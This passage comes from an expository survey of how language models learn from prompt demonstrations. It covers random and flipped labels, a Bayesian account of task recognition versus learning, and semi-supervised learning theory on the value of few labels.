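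Yoo and colleagues objected in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) that averages over many datasets hid large effects. For each of 17 classification datasets, they fitted a straight line to accuracy as a function of the percentage of correctly labelled demonstrations. The slope averaged 0.309 in their own setup, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. Random labelling gets about half the labels right in a two-label task, so at this slope it would lower accuracy by about 15 points, far more than Min and colleagues had reported.

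The slopes ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest on a hate-speech dataset. Most of the small slopes came from tasks on which the models barely beat guessing even with correct labels. Bad demonstrations can't lower accuracy much on such tasks, so including them makes labels look unimportant. The slopes were also smaller under the channel method, which Min and colleagues had used for some of their main results.

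Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the models' probabilities as well as their accuracy, using from zero demonstrations up to as many as would fit. With random labels, LLaMA-2 70B assigned a lower probability to the correct answer on all nine of their tasks. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the average log probability fell by 0.51, which cuts a typical probability by about two fifths. Accuracy often changed much less, because the most probable label can stay the same while its probability falls.

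They gave four reasons why Min and colleagues had found so little difference between correct and random labels. Accuracy is an insensitive measure, 16 demonstrations are too few for the full effect, only one of the models had more than 20 billion weights, and scores on some tasks were probably near guessing level. Pan and colleagues found the same trend with model size. The gap was small for small models and grew with both model size and the number of demonstrations.

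Kossen and colleagues then built a task that could not have been in the pretraining data. They collected private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who had written each one. All the LLaMA-2 models beat guessing, and larger ones did better. Pretraining might have taught a model what identifying an author involves, but only the prompt could teach it how these two people write. This is the best evidence in the dispute that demonstrations can teach a new rule. A sceptic could still reply that the model recognised a familiar contrast, such as terse versus chatty. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model maps patterns in the demonstrations back to concepts from pretraining. Even then, the model would need the labels, because nothing else in the prompt shows which author is terse.

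Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, examined attention heads, the components of a Transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They gave each head a recognition score, based on whether its output pointed towards the set of labels in the prompt, and a learning score, based on whether it favoured the correct label over the others. In Llama 3 8B, disabling the 3% of heads with the highest recognition scores cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the 3% with the highest learning scores lowered accuracy by about 30% but lowered the share of valid labels by only about 10%.

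When the letters of the demonstrations' inputs were scrambled, leaving no mapping to learn, disabling the learning heads made almost no difference. Recognising a task and learning one are therefore at least partly separable in the network. But recognition here means identifying the available labels. Sentiment and genre use the same labels in the editor's prompt, so recognition heads could not tell the two tasks apart.

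### Flipped labels and model size

Unlike a random label, which carries no information, a flipped label contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the ordinary labels, so on a two-label task an accuracy below 50% meant the model was following the flipped demonstrations. With every label flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while smaller models mostly stayed at or above chance. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", the small models lost more accuracy than the large ones because they depended more on the meaning of the label words.

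The researchers concluded that the ability to override pretraining emerges with size, but their evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. No GPT-3 model's accuracy fell clearly below 50%, even with 175 billion weights, and the researchers classed all of these models as "small" because they behaved alike, which makes the argument partly circular. Google's PaLM models are a better comparison because they differ only in size, and their accuracy fell as low as 31%. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports a similar experiment with 16 demonstrations and 1,000 queries per dataset. Larger models were again more affected by flipped labels, in both base and chat versions.

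Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM tuned to follow instructions, never scored below guessing level however many labels were flipped, but it learned the labels "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM did. At 8 billion weights, the improvement was 9.6%. Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning strengthens both the learning of new mappings and the reliance on familiar meanings, but strengthens the reliance more. This can't be true of post-training in general, since text-davinci-002 was also post-trained.

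Kossen and colleagues disagreed with Wei and colleagues about both small and large models. In their experiments, small models did change their predictions in response to flipped labels, and large ones did not fully adopt them. Accuracy on the flipped rule rose above guessing, but the models remained much less certain than with ordinary labels, and the improvement levelled off. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped only at first. When the labels were the letters A and B, the models learned either assignment of letters to classes equally well, more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the flipped ones.

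The two sets of results are compatible, since a model can follow flipped labels on most queries and still be less confident in its answers. Kossen and colleagues also concluded that no number of demonstrations would remove the effect of pretraining, but they based this on curves that ended at their models' context limit of a few thousand tokens. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) used far longer prompts and found that many demonstrations could override pretraining biases where a few could not. The plateau may therefore have been a limit of the earlier models and prompt lengths. Flipped labels remain difficult with shorter prompts. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone still "struggles severely with flipped labels", while fine-tuning does significantly better.

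### How one predictor can do both

These results might suggest that a model contains two different procedures and switches between them. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, showed that a single Bayesian predictor can produce both kinds of behaviour. In their model, each input $x$ is a list of numbers scattered around a centre $\mu$, and each output is $y = w\cdot x$ plus some noise. The weights $w$ define the rule. A task is therefore a pair $(\mu, w)$, which specifies the kind of inputs as well as the rule. Pretraining tasks come in groups, and the prior is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves:

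$$P(\mu,w)=\sum_m \pi_m\,\mathcal N(\mu\mid\mu_m,\sigma_\mu^2 I)\;\mathcal N(w\mid w_m,\sigma_w^2 I).$$

Group $m$ has weight $\pi_m$, and its tasks cluster around the centre $(\mu_m, w_m)$. The spreads $\sigma_\mu$ and $\sigma_w$ measure how much tasks within a group differ. One group might contain slight variations on sentiment analysis, and another might contain variations on sorting by genre.

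Lin and Lee prove that the posterior after the demonstrations is again a Gaussian mixture, with new weights $\tilde\pi_m$ and new centres $\tilde w_m$. The best prediction for the query is

$$\hat y = x\cdot\sum_m \tilde\pi_m\,\tilde w_m .$$

Demonstrations can thus change the answer by re-weighting the groups or by shifting their centres. Re-weighting selects among familiar kinds of task, which is recognition. Shifting is learning, because it moves every group towards the rule in the demonstrations, even if no pretraining task had exactly that rule.

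To see why re-weighting comes first, take inputs that are single numbers with an average square of 1, and let the demonstrations follow a rule $w^*$ without noise. The new centre of each group after $n$ demonstrations is then

$$\tilde w_m=\frac{w_m+n\delta\,w^*}{1+n\delta},\qquad \delta=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_y^2},$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the noise in pretraining. The centre has covered a fraction $n\delta/(1+n\delta)$ of the distance to $w^*$. If the tasks in each group were very similar, $\delta$ is small and this happens slowly. The weights change by multiplication, as in the odds calculation. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01 and each demonstration triples the odds of one group against another. After five demonstrations, even odds have become 243 to 1, while the centres have covered less than 5% of the distance. They need 100 demonstrations to get halfway.

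This kind of learning is consistent with the fact that a task with a prior of zero can never become more probable. A bell curve is never exactly zero, so every task has some prior probability, however small. The "new" task is one that pretraining made very improbable, and enough demonstrations can compensate for that.

#### Why a few demonstrations can make things worse

Lin and Lee base their first prediction on re-weighting taking effect before shifting. If re-weighting favours the wrong group, error should rise until shifting brings it down again.

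Some invented numbers show this. Let there be two equally probable groups, with $w=-1$ and $w=+1$, and let the intended rule be $w^*=0.6$. With no demonstrations the predictor averages the two groups and uses 0, so its squared error in $w$ is 0.36. Now suppose the demonstrations' inputs look like those of the $-1$ group, so much so that each demonstration triples that group's odds even though the labels fit the other group better. With $\delta=0.05$, the predictor does as follows:

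| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $w$ it uses | 0 | −0.45 | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.54 | −0.29 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Squared error | 0.36 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.31 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The error grows almost fivefold within four demonstrations because nearly all the weight goes to the wrong group. After that, the weights hardly matter. Both centres drift towards 0.6, and the predictor's error returns to its starting level after about 33 demonstrations. Under the general theorem, error must rise at some point before it falls if the groups are tight enough and the group closest to the demonstrations, counting both inputs and labels, predicts worse than the model does with no demonstrations.

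Lin and Lee offer this as an explanation for GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, where one demonstration lowered accuracy but more demonstrations raised it. Xie and colleagues had attributed the drop to the prompt's unfamiliar layout. The LAMBADA results aren't enough to choose between the two explanations, especially because the test without demonstrations used a different layout.

Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 one demonstration of translation from English to Korean, in which the English sentence was "What is the color of apple?", and then a query asking about the colour of a banana. The model replied in Korean that bananas are yellow. It took the output language from the demonstration, but the question in the input led it to answer instead of translate. One example doesn't establish how often this happens, but it does show that inputs can lead a real model to the wrong task.

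#### Why wrong labels help only for a while

The other prediction concerns demonstrations with misleading labels. Suppose the user wants a familiar task with the rule $w_\alpha$, but the demonstrations' labels follow a different rule $w^*$. If the demonstrations still resemble the familiar group more than any other, re-weighting soon selects it, and the model does what the user wants. Shifting then pulls the group's centre away from $w_\alpha$. In the single-number case, once the right group has nearly all the weight, the squared error is

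$$\left(\frac{n\delta}{1+n\delta}\right)^{2}(w_\alpha-w^*)^2 .$$

With $\delta=0.01$, the error reaches less than 1% of its eventual size after ten demonstrations, 25% after 100, and 83% after 1,000. Wrong labels do serious harm only in long prompts, which would reconcile the results from Min and colleagues with those from Kossen and colleagues.

Lin and Lee tested this on GPT-4 with a biased form of addition, whose answers differ from the ordinary sums. Subtracting their error rates from 100% gives the share of answers that fitted each rule:

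| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 25.0% | 63.8% | 66.1% | 50.7% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Biased addition | 0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 39.5% | 75.6% | 83.2% |
| Neither | 75.0% | 34.5% | 29.8% | 9.8% | 3.7% | 1.9% |

One or two demonstrations with wrong answers made GPT-4 much better at ordinary addition, presumably because they showed that the task was some kind of addition. With eight, it mostly followed the biased rule instead. The change was complete at 16 demonstrations, the number with which Min and colleagues had found almost no effect, so how many demonstrations count as "few" depends heavily on the task and the model.

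They also repeated the experiment with random labels on Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Llama 2, using more than the 32 demonstrations at which earlier tests had stopped. The error rate began to rise much sooner with random labels than with correct ones, as the theory predicts. Kossen and colleagues had already seen the probability of correct answers fall in long prompts with random labels. But the error rate might also rise because a capable model works out that the labels are random and starts giving random labels itself. That is also a form of learning from the prompt, but not the form the theory describes.

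Lin and Lee's theory matches language models only qualitatively. It assumes linear rules, noiseless labels in the prompt and a perfectly pretrained predictor, and nobody can measure $\delta$ in a language model. The theory does explain why adding demonstrations can reverse a conclusion drawn from a short prompt.

### Demonstrations that contradict prior knowledge

Recent studies have retested flipped labels on newer and mostly smaller models. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models (1 to 12 billion weights) with up to eight flipped-label demonstrations, and concluded that models of this size cannot override what label words mean. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero across thousands of predictions.

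That number doesn't show whether a model follows the inverted demonstrations. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and its inversion. When there are two labels, the inversion is always the other label, so no answer can match both. A model would score zero whether it followed the inverted demonstrations perfectly or ignored them.

The ordinary accuracy figures are more useful. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the tasks with two labels, using eight demonstrations:

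| Task | Accuracy with no demonstrations | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with inverted labels | Agreement with the inverted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 69.2% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 55.3% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

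The last two columns always add up to 100%, because each answer matches exactly one of the two labels. On film reviews, the model followed the inverted labels about 52% of the time, barely above chance but up from below 10% at the start. One inverted demonstration lowered accuracy on sentiment by only 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the model was still moving towards the inverted rule when the experiment stopped. GPT-4 passed through a similar stage at about four demonstrations of biased addition.

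The prompts also kept an instruction to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, so the demonstrations had to override both the task description and the meanings of the labels. The study shows that eight inverted demonstrations do not reliably reverse the labels a model of this size gives under such an instruction, but not that more demonstrations would fail.

On duplicate questions, by contrast, demonstrations with every label wrong raised accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%, which was most of the gain that correct labels brought. The model seems to have needed the demonstrations mainly to recognise the task, as Min and colleagues described. Inverted labels badly misled the same model on one task but helped it on another, even though the number of demonstrations was the same.

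In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion with models of only about a billion weights. They compared Transformers with state-space models, which compress the preceding text into a running summary instead of looking back at each token, and with hybrids of the two. On tasks such as hate-speech detection and sentiment analysis, they replaced each correct label with a wrong one according to a consistent rule, then scored the models on that rule. All the models did better with demonstrations than without them, and those with attention improved most as the prompts grew.

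Without demonstrations, a model that is good at the ordinary task will score very badly on the flipped one, so even a large gain can leave it near chance. On SST-2, demonstrations raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's agreement with the inverted labels from 9.6% to only 52.6%. The gains show that all three designs respond to contradictory demonstrations, but a model must score well above 50% before anyone can say that it has adopted the flipped rule. In a separate test, accuracy varied strongly with the share of correct labels, contrary to what Min and colleagues had found. Adding demonstrations lowered accuracy when a quarter or fewer of the labels were correct.

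Models seem to contradict prior knowledge more easily when they already have another way to do the task. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, studied models that take both images and text. When asked how many legs a three-legged peacock has, such a model often says two, because peacocks normally have two. The researchers edited pictures so that the correct answers to questions about counting, colour, shape, direction and spatial position conflicted with the usual ones. They gave the models up to 32 demonstrations, balanced as far as possible between the different answers and between ordinary and edited pictures.

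Sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 points on the edited pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-weight version gained 15.1 points on edited pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. These gaps suggest that the demonstrations taught more than the answer format, because learning the format alone should have helped equally on both kinds of picture. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the edited pictures.

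The researchers also blocked the parts of the image representation that suggested the usual answer, such as those for "peacock". This improved Qwen3-VL 32B's counting by 14.2 points without any demonstrations. The model could evidently count the legs but had been relying on its knowledge of animals instead. Demonstrations did not reliably help where the skill itself was weak. When the task was to count 8 to 16 plain shapes, which involves no misleading knowledge, they raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others.

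Strictly speaking, the model recognised a known task from these demonstrations rather than learning a new one. They switched it from one familiar way of answering to another that fit the literal wording of the question. Following inverted sentiment labels is harder because they conflict with the instruction, the meaning of the words and the model's habits.

### What each mode requires

To recognise a task, the model must already be able to do it, and the prompt must make it easy to identify. Typical inputs, natural label words and a familiar layout all help, and a handful of demonstrations may be enough. A few wrong labels often do little harm, but they do more in longer prompts, and may also do more when two familiar tasks share the same inputs and labels, as sentiment and genre do.

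Learning a new task depends on the input-label pairs from the start. It needs consistent labels, usually more demonstrations, and a model that can use them, which in most of these experiments meant a larger one. The new rule should also rely on things the model already does reliably, because demonstrations have seldom fixed a weak skill. Labels that already mean the opposite make learning harder. If the editor wanted reversed labels, it would be better to demonstrate the task with A and B, then replace them with the reversed words outside the model.

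The editor can check which mode a prompt relies on by shuffling the labels among the demonstrations and running the test queries again. If accuracy and the model's probabilities barely change, the model is recognising a task it had already learned and has picked up very little about the magazine's own scheme from the labels.

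## What semi-supervised learning theory says about few labelled examples

A few demonstrations can be enough because the model did most of its learning before anyone wrote the prompt. Statisticians analysed a similar division of labour in the 1990s. *Improved Generalization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Mey and Loog, 2022) describes semi-supervised learning as the setting in which a learner has both labelled and unlabelled data. Labels are usually scarce because people have to supply them, while unlabelled inputs cost almost nothing.

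In the analogy with prompting, pretraining text corresponds to the unlabelled data and demonstrations correspond to the labels. During pretraining, the model's internal representations (the lists of numbers it computes from text) come to reflect what kinds of text exist and how they differ. The model has already learned what praise looks like, so the demonstrations only have to show that the editor wants reviews sorted by praise and that the label for praise is 1.

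Unlabelled data can help only if the inputs carry some information about the labels. As Sinha and Belkin explain in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, unlabelled data come from $p(x)$, but the learner needs information about $p(x,y)$, so it has to assume some connection between the two. The best-known such assumption, the cluster assumption, is that inputs fall into clusters whose members share a label. The learner then has to label a few clusters instead of a great many inputs.

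Suppose the editor's reviews form four equally common clusters: liked comedies, panned comedies, liked dramas and panned dramas. With two labels there are $2^4 = 16$ ways to label the clusters, including by sentiment and by genre. The four demonstrations in the editor's first prompt came only from liked comedies and panned dramas. They leave four labellings open: sentiment, genre, a rule that calls only liked comedies positive, and a rule that calls everything except panned dramas positive. Adding more liked comedies would not eliminate any of these, but adding one panned comedy and one liked drama would leave only one.

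If the editor draws $n$ demonstrations at random, any given cluster goes unlabelled with probability $(3/4)^n$. The chance that this happens to at least one of the four is therefore at most

$$4\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^n,$$

which is 40% for 8 demonstrations and 4% for 16. Every further eight reduce it by another factor of ten. An editor who deliberately picks one review from each cluster needs only four.

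Random sampling works much worse when a cluster is rare. If panned comedies made up 3% of the archive, sixteen random demonstrations would include none of them 61% of the time, and the editor would need 99 to be 95% sure of including at least one.

### Exponential gains from labels

Real clusters overlap, so a single label can mislead. Castelli and Cover worked out the consequences in papers of 1995 and 1996. Their learner faces two classes and knows exactly how the inputs in each are distributed, but not which label belongs to which class or how common each class is. As Sinha and Belkin state the theorem, with $l$ labelled and $u$ unlabelled examples,

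$$\text{error} - \text{Bayes error rate} = O\!\left(\frac{1}{u}\right) + e^{-Dl + o(l)},$$

$$D = -\log\left(2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\int\sqrt{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}\,dx\right).$$

The first term shrinks in proportion to $1/u$, and $o(l)$ is a correction that becomes negligible relative to $l$ as $l$ grows. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the densities of the two classes, and $\eta$ is the share of inputs in the first class. The integral measures how much the classes overlap, from 0 when they are separate to 1 when they are identical. The theorem also requires $u$ to grow somewhat faster than the cube of $l$.

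If two equally common classes follow bell curves of the same width, with centres four standard deviations apart, $D$ is 2. Ignoring the correction, each label then multiplies the second term by about 0.14, so three labels bring it below 1%. At two standard deviations, $D$ is only 0.5, and getting below 1% takes ten labels. The term shrinks exponentially for the same reason as in the Bayesian account of prompting.

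Ratsaby and Venkatesh dropped the strong assumption that the learner knows both distributions exactly. They studied two bell-shaped classes in $d$ dimensions, whose centres the learner estimates from $u$ unlabelled examples. The part of the excess error that depends on labels still falls exponentially with the number of labelled examples, but the rest falls only as $d/u^{1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many unlabelled examples. In this sense labelled examples are exponentially more valuable than unlabelled ones, but only because the learner has already used the unlabelled data to estimate the classes.

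### Ruling out candidate rules without labels

Balcan and Blum (2009), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, object that models of this kind essentially assume the data allow only one natural distinction. A collection of documents usually allows several, as the editor's reviews do.

In their alternative, the user supplies a notion of compatibility, a score for how well a candidate rule suits the distribution of inputs. For example, a rule might lose points for every input close to its boundary, on the assumption that good rules pass between clusters rather than through them. Computing this score requires no labels, so unlabelled data can shrink the set of candidates before the learner uses any labels.

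Let $C$ be a finite set of rules that includes the intended one. Call a rule's incompatibility the share of inputs on which it violates the assumption, and let $C(\epsilon)$ be the rules whose incompatibility is at most $\epsilon$. If the intended rule is fully compatible, the following numbers of examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that every rule consistent with the labels and with the assumption has an error of at most $\epsilon$:

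$$m_{\text{unlabelled}} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\ln|C| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right], \qquad m_{\text{labelled}} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\ln|C(\epsilon)| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right].$$

For a million candidate rules, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, the first formula gives 175 unlabelled examples. If only 16 of the rules are compatible, the second formula gives 65 labelled examples. A learner choosing among all million rules would need 175 labelled examples.

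Sixty-five labelled examples is still more than most prompts contain, and far more than the 16 demonstrations in the four-cluster example. The general bound must cover cases where compatible rules differ only slightly. In the four-cluster example, any two labellings disagree on at least a quarter of the inputs, because the clusters are equal in size. Balcan and Blum show that when compatible rules differ this widely, learning can need fewer than $1/\epsilon$ labels. In co-training, each input has two parts that both reveal the label, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to that page. If the two parts are independent given the label, a single labelled example is enough to learn a linear rule. Short prompts probably depend on pretraining to create a similar situation, leaving a few plausible tasks that differ widely on the inputs at hand.

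A mistaken assumption raises the number of labels needed. If the intended rule has incompatibility $t$, the learner must keep every rule with incompatibility up to $t+2\epsilon$, which may be a much larger set. Balcan and Blum point out that unlabelled data can then hurt, because rules that fit the clusters better rank above the intended one. They guard against this by alternating between that ranking and one fixed in advance, with only a small constant overhead. Someone writing a prompt can't do this, because pretraining has already fixed the model's ranking of tasks.

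### When unlabelled data give little or no help

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) studied how much unlabelled data help a learner that assumes nothing about the labels. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, which amounts to unlimited unlabelled data. For rules that call every number up to some threshold positive, $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ labels are enough to reach error $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ without that knowledge, and the learner needs about half as many with it. For an error of 5% with 95% confidence, their upper bounds are 60 labels without the knowledge and 37 with it.

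Knowing the distribution of inputs reduces the number of labelled examples needed to learn a threshold because it helps place the threshold in the gap between the highest positive example and the lowest negative one. The best place is the point that splits the probability in the gap equally, which can't be found without knowing the distribution. The distribution gives no further help, because stretching and compressing the number line can make any smooth distribution uniform while a threshold remains a threshold. Its shape therefore contains no information about where the true threshold lies. Ben-David and colleagues conjecture that the gain is similarly limited for other families of rules, although for some much richer families it has no upper limit.

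Ben-David and colleagues also show that it can do harm to assume, reasonable as it sounds, that the best boundary lies where inputs are sparsest. If the negative inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and the positive ones a wider curve centred at 4, a learner that makes this assumption will make about a quarter more errors than the best boundary, however many unlabelled inputs it has. If the curves are equally wide and their centres are two standard deviations apart, the best boundary runs through the point where inputs are densest. Castelli and Cover's learner could still find this boundary because it is given the shape of both curves. A learner that assumes only that classes form clusters could not, and Ben-David and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to check such assumptions.

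Singh, Nowak and Zhu, in *Unlabeled data*, published the same year, reach a more encouraging conclusion. They compare the gap between clusters with the typical distance between neighbouring data points. In $d$ dimensions this distance is roughly $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ labelled examples and $m^{-1/d}$ for $m$ unlabelled ones. When the clusters do not overlap, there are three cases:

| Gap between clusters | Can the learner find the clusters? | Do unlabelled data help? |
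|---|---|---|
| Wider than the spacing of labelled examples | Yes, from the labelled examples alone | No |
| Narrower than that, but wider than the spacing of unlabelled examples | Only with the unlabelled examples | Yes |
| Narrower than the spacing of unlabelled examples | No | No |

The gain in the middle case can be very large. If one label is more likely than not in one cluster and less likely than not in the other, the excess error falls exponentially in $n$ with unlabelled data, whereas without it no method can guarantee better than about $n^{-1/d}$. This requires the number of unlabelled examples to grow exponentially with $n$.

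These results conflict less than they seem to. On a line of length 1, sixteen labelled examples lie about 0.06 apart, which is enough to reveal most clusters. In a ten-dimensional cube of side 1, they lie about 0.76 apart, while a billion unlabelled examples lie about 0.13 apart. Ben-David and colleagues worked mainly on the line. Prompting involves few labels, an enormous amount of text and inputs that vary in many ways, so it looks much more like the middle row of the table. Even under a strong version of the cluster assumption, Ben-David and colleagues' upper limit on the saving is a factor of $d$, which allows a large saving when $d$ is large.

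### Where pretraining differs from unlabelled data

All these theorems assume that the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, but the pretraining text did not come from the editor's archive. If the magazine's critics wrote in a private shorthand, the model might have learned nothing from web text about how to group their reviews. Transfer-learning theory covers bounds on moving from one distribution to another.

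A semi-supervised learner also finds clusters afresh for each task, whereas a prompted model has frozen weights and may not represent the clusters that the task needs. Sinha and Belkin's main result suggests how error would then depend on the number of labels, $l$. They assume that the learner's model of each class is off by a small amount, $\epsilon_2$. The error falls exponentially with $l$ until it is about $\epsilon_2$ above the Bayes error rate. After that, the excess falls as $1/\sqrt{l}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Beyond a certain point, more unlabelled data do not help.

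A language model with slightly wrong clusters might similarly improve quickly over the first few demonstrations and slowly after that. Lin and Lee's model of prompting also has a fast phase and a slow one. However, the slow phase in Sinha and Belkin's analysis requires the learner to switch to a more flexible method, and there is no proof that a frozen network will do so.

In another respect, pretraining text is more useful than unlabelled data because much of it contains labels. Reviews on the web come with star ratings, and people write "a positive review" next to the review they are describing. With no labelled examples, Castelli and Cover's learner can only guess which class is which, but a language model can often sort film reviews correctly without any demonstrations. The theory also treats labels as arbitrary names, so learning reversed labels should take exactly as many examples as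 learning the usual ones. The experiments with flipped labels contradict this. The analogy works best for labels with no prior meaning, such as the letters A and B.

If the model's clusters cut across the intended labels, demonstrations can make it confident of the wrong task. Suppose a model separates reviews by genre but not by sentiment. Half the reviews are of comedies and half are of dramas, and 80% of the comedy reviews and 30% of the drama reviews are positive. A learner that gives each cluster its most common label should call comedies positive and dramas negative. With nine demonstrations of each genre, it will choose this labelling about 88% of the time, and with many more it almost always will, but the labelling will still be wrong for a quarter of all reviews.

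A model that can also represent sentiment can recover if the demonstrations include negative reviews of comedies. The editor's first magazine published no such reviews, so the outcome with its demonstrations depends on which features the model tends to use.

### Unlabelled inputs inside the prompt

Unlabelled inputs in the prompt itself can come from the right distribution. For example, the editor could paste fifty unlabelled reviews next to eight labelled ones. Three recent papers study whether a transformer can use such inputs, mostly with small networks that read lists of numbers instead of text.

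The number of layers turns out to matter. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, scatter the inputs of one class around a centre $\mu$ and those of the other around $-\mu$. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, with 0 for a missing label. They prove that the best network with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the Transformer's attention, estimates the centre from the sum

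$$\sum_i y_i x_i .$$

An unlabelled input has $y_i = 0$, so it contributes nothing. In the experiments with ten labels, adding thousands of unlabelled inputs made no difference to this network.

With a second layer, the network can first give each input a provisional label:

$$y_i \;\leftarrow\; y_i + c\sum_j (x_i\cdot x_j)\,y_j .$$

An unlabelled input that resembles positive examples gets a positive value, which the next layer uses as if it were a real label. This resembles expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm that alternates between guessing the missing labels and re-estimating the classes. Further layers repeat the process and can also transform the inputs, which amplifies the direction in which the inputs vary most, the line through the two centres. The number of steps a network can reproduce grows quickly with depth, because $L$ layers can compute polynomials of degree $(3^L-3)/2$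 in the matrix that records how the inputs vary together. The degree is 3 for two layers and 120 for five.

Given unlimited unlabelled inputs, two layers can reach an error of

$$Q\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt{l}}{\sigma}\right) - 2\,Q\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)Q\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt{l}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise, $l$ the number of labels, and $Q(z)$ the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term is the Bayes error rate. The second is the chance that the labels point to the wrong end of the line, which falls exponentially in $l$. This is Castelli and Cover's division of labour carried out within one prompt. For $\sigma = 1$, the error is 26.7% with one label, 17.4% with four and 15.9% with ten. The one-layer network, with ten labels and inputs of ten numbers each, has an error of about 24%.

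Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, cover any number of classes and use the nonlinear attention of real transformers. They construct a four-layer network that writes out its estimates of the class centres, reads them back and refines them over several rounds, a numerical version of chain-of-thought reasoning. With $N$ labelled and $M$ unlabelled inputs, the squared error of the estimated centres is at most proportional to

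$$\frac{1}{N + M^{1/4}} .$$

In this bound, 10,000 unlabelled inputs are worth only ten labelled ones. The proof also requires enough labels to put the first estimates near the true centres, since refinement from a bad start can settle on the wrong clusters. The bound appears pessimistic, because in simulations with three classes and five labels, 10 or 20 unlabelled inputs already improved accuracy, and more so when the data were less noisy. Liu and Yang also prove that training can find the required weights, but only when three of the four layers are fixed in advance.

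Clusters need not be round. Fan, Rosu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning*, built a transformer whose first stage uses all the inputs to identify which ones lie close together along a curved surface, and whose second stage spreads the labels over that surface. After training only on simple shapes such as spheres and cones, it classified generated images, given in sequences of 100, with over 62% accuracy from three labels and about 77% from fifteen. They also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on photographs with 3% of the labels. It performed poorly until it had trained on about 1,200 tasks, then improved sharply, just as its representations began to separate the classes. Evidently depth alone was not enough, and the network needed to train on many tasks to learn to use the unlabelled inputs.

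The evidence on ordinary data is mixed. Li and colleagues gave TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to classify rows of tables, ten labelled and ten unlabelled rows. They fed its predictions for the unlabelled rows back into the prompt as provisional labels and repeated this five times. Average accuracy over 17 datasets rose from 68.8% to 73.2%, mostly in the first two rounds. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the datasets.

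The largest gains, of 9 to 13 points, came from four datasets in which one class is much more common than the other. On all four, always answering with the more common class would have scored higher than the improved model. Some of the gain may therefore come from a bias towards the common answer rather than from doing the task better. Such a bias cannot explain the improvement on one evenly balanced dataset, from 71.3% to 77.1%, but four other balanced or nearly balanced datasets gained less than half a point each.

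None of these experiments gave a language model unlabelled text. Most of the networks had trained on tasks in which clusters and labels matched, so they had learned the cluster assumption. A language model may have learned something similar from ordinary documents, but these results don't establish that it has. Even a model that used unlabelled reviews perfectly could not tell from them whether to sort by sentiment or genre, because both rules fit the same four clusters. The unlabelled reviews may be more useful to the editor, who can look through them for panned comedies and label a few.

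## What transfer-learning theory says about tasks outside pretraining

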